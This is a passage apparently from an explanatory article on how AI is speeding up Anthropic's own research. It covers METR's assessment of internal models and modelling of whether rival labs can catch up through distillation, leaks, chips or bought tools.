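METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks. Experiments may need more chips than companies can get, AI may find the easy improvements first, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A chip shortage would slow the leader, but it could slow a follower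 with fewer chips even more.

For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of working alone. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

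### How much followers could still learn

A leader can lower d by releasing less, and Buck expects a company with a secure lead to do so. He also thinks companies have a commercial reason to sell finished products, such as research assistants and coding tools, that reveal little about the models inside them. If the leader stopped selling access to its best models, followers would also lose the answers they use for distillation.

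Anthropic already has stronger models than the ones it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. The estimated acceleration of Anthropic's development rose from 1.7x to 1.9x when METR included new internal models, so testing only public models would have missed part of the change.

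Secrecy also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL. Outsiders must take much of METR's conclusion on trust. California's officials may learn somewhat more, because a state law requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally.

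Automation could also make departing researchers less useful to rivals, because they would remember fewer of the experiments. If an AI system runs a thousand experiments overnight, most of the results stay in the company's records, and the company may train its next model on them. A researcher's new employer may also lack an AI system good enough for the researcher to work in the same way. Nobody has measured this effect, and it should be small as long as people direct most of the research.

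Gan estimates that if the follower learned from the leader half as fast, it would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. If the follower's research capacity grew half as fast, a rough stand-in for restrictions on chips, it would need 13.3 months. This suggests that secrecy could protect a lead better than chip controls. But the result depends heavily on Gan's assumption about catch-up time, which implies that the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. Gan also does not estimate how hard either measure would be to carry out.

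Leaks would have the opposite effect. A thief who copied the weights of an AI that does research would get both the latest advance and a system that helps to make the next one. In the simplified model, this would raise b as well as d.

A follower might also buy the same help. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding tools to the public, and a rival's engineers can use them unless the seller blocks their access. If companies sold AI researchers the same way, followers' research would speed up too, and the lag might stay at four months. Companies have a strong reason to sell because they need the income to pay for chips. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, in what KSL reported could be the largest initial public offering ever. But it could keep its newest model for itself and sell the previous one, leaving its customers a generation behind.

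A follower would also need computing power for its AI researchers. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same system and would have fewer chips left to test their ideas. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up if the leader halted, even if it learned nothing from the leader.
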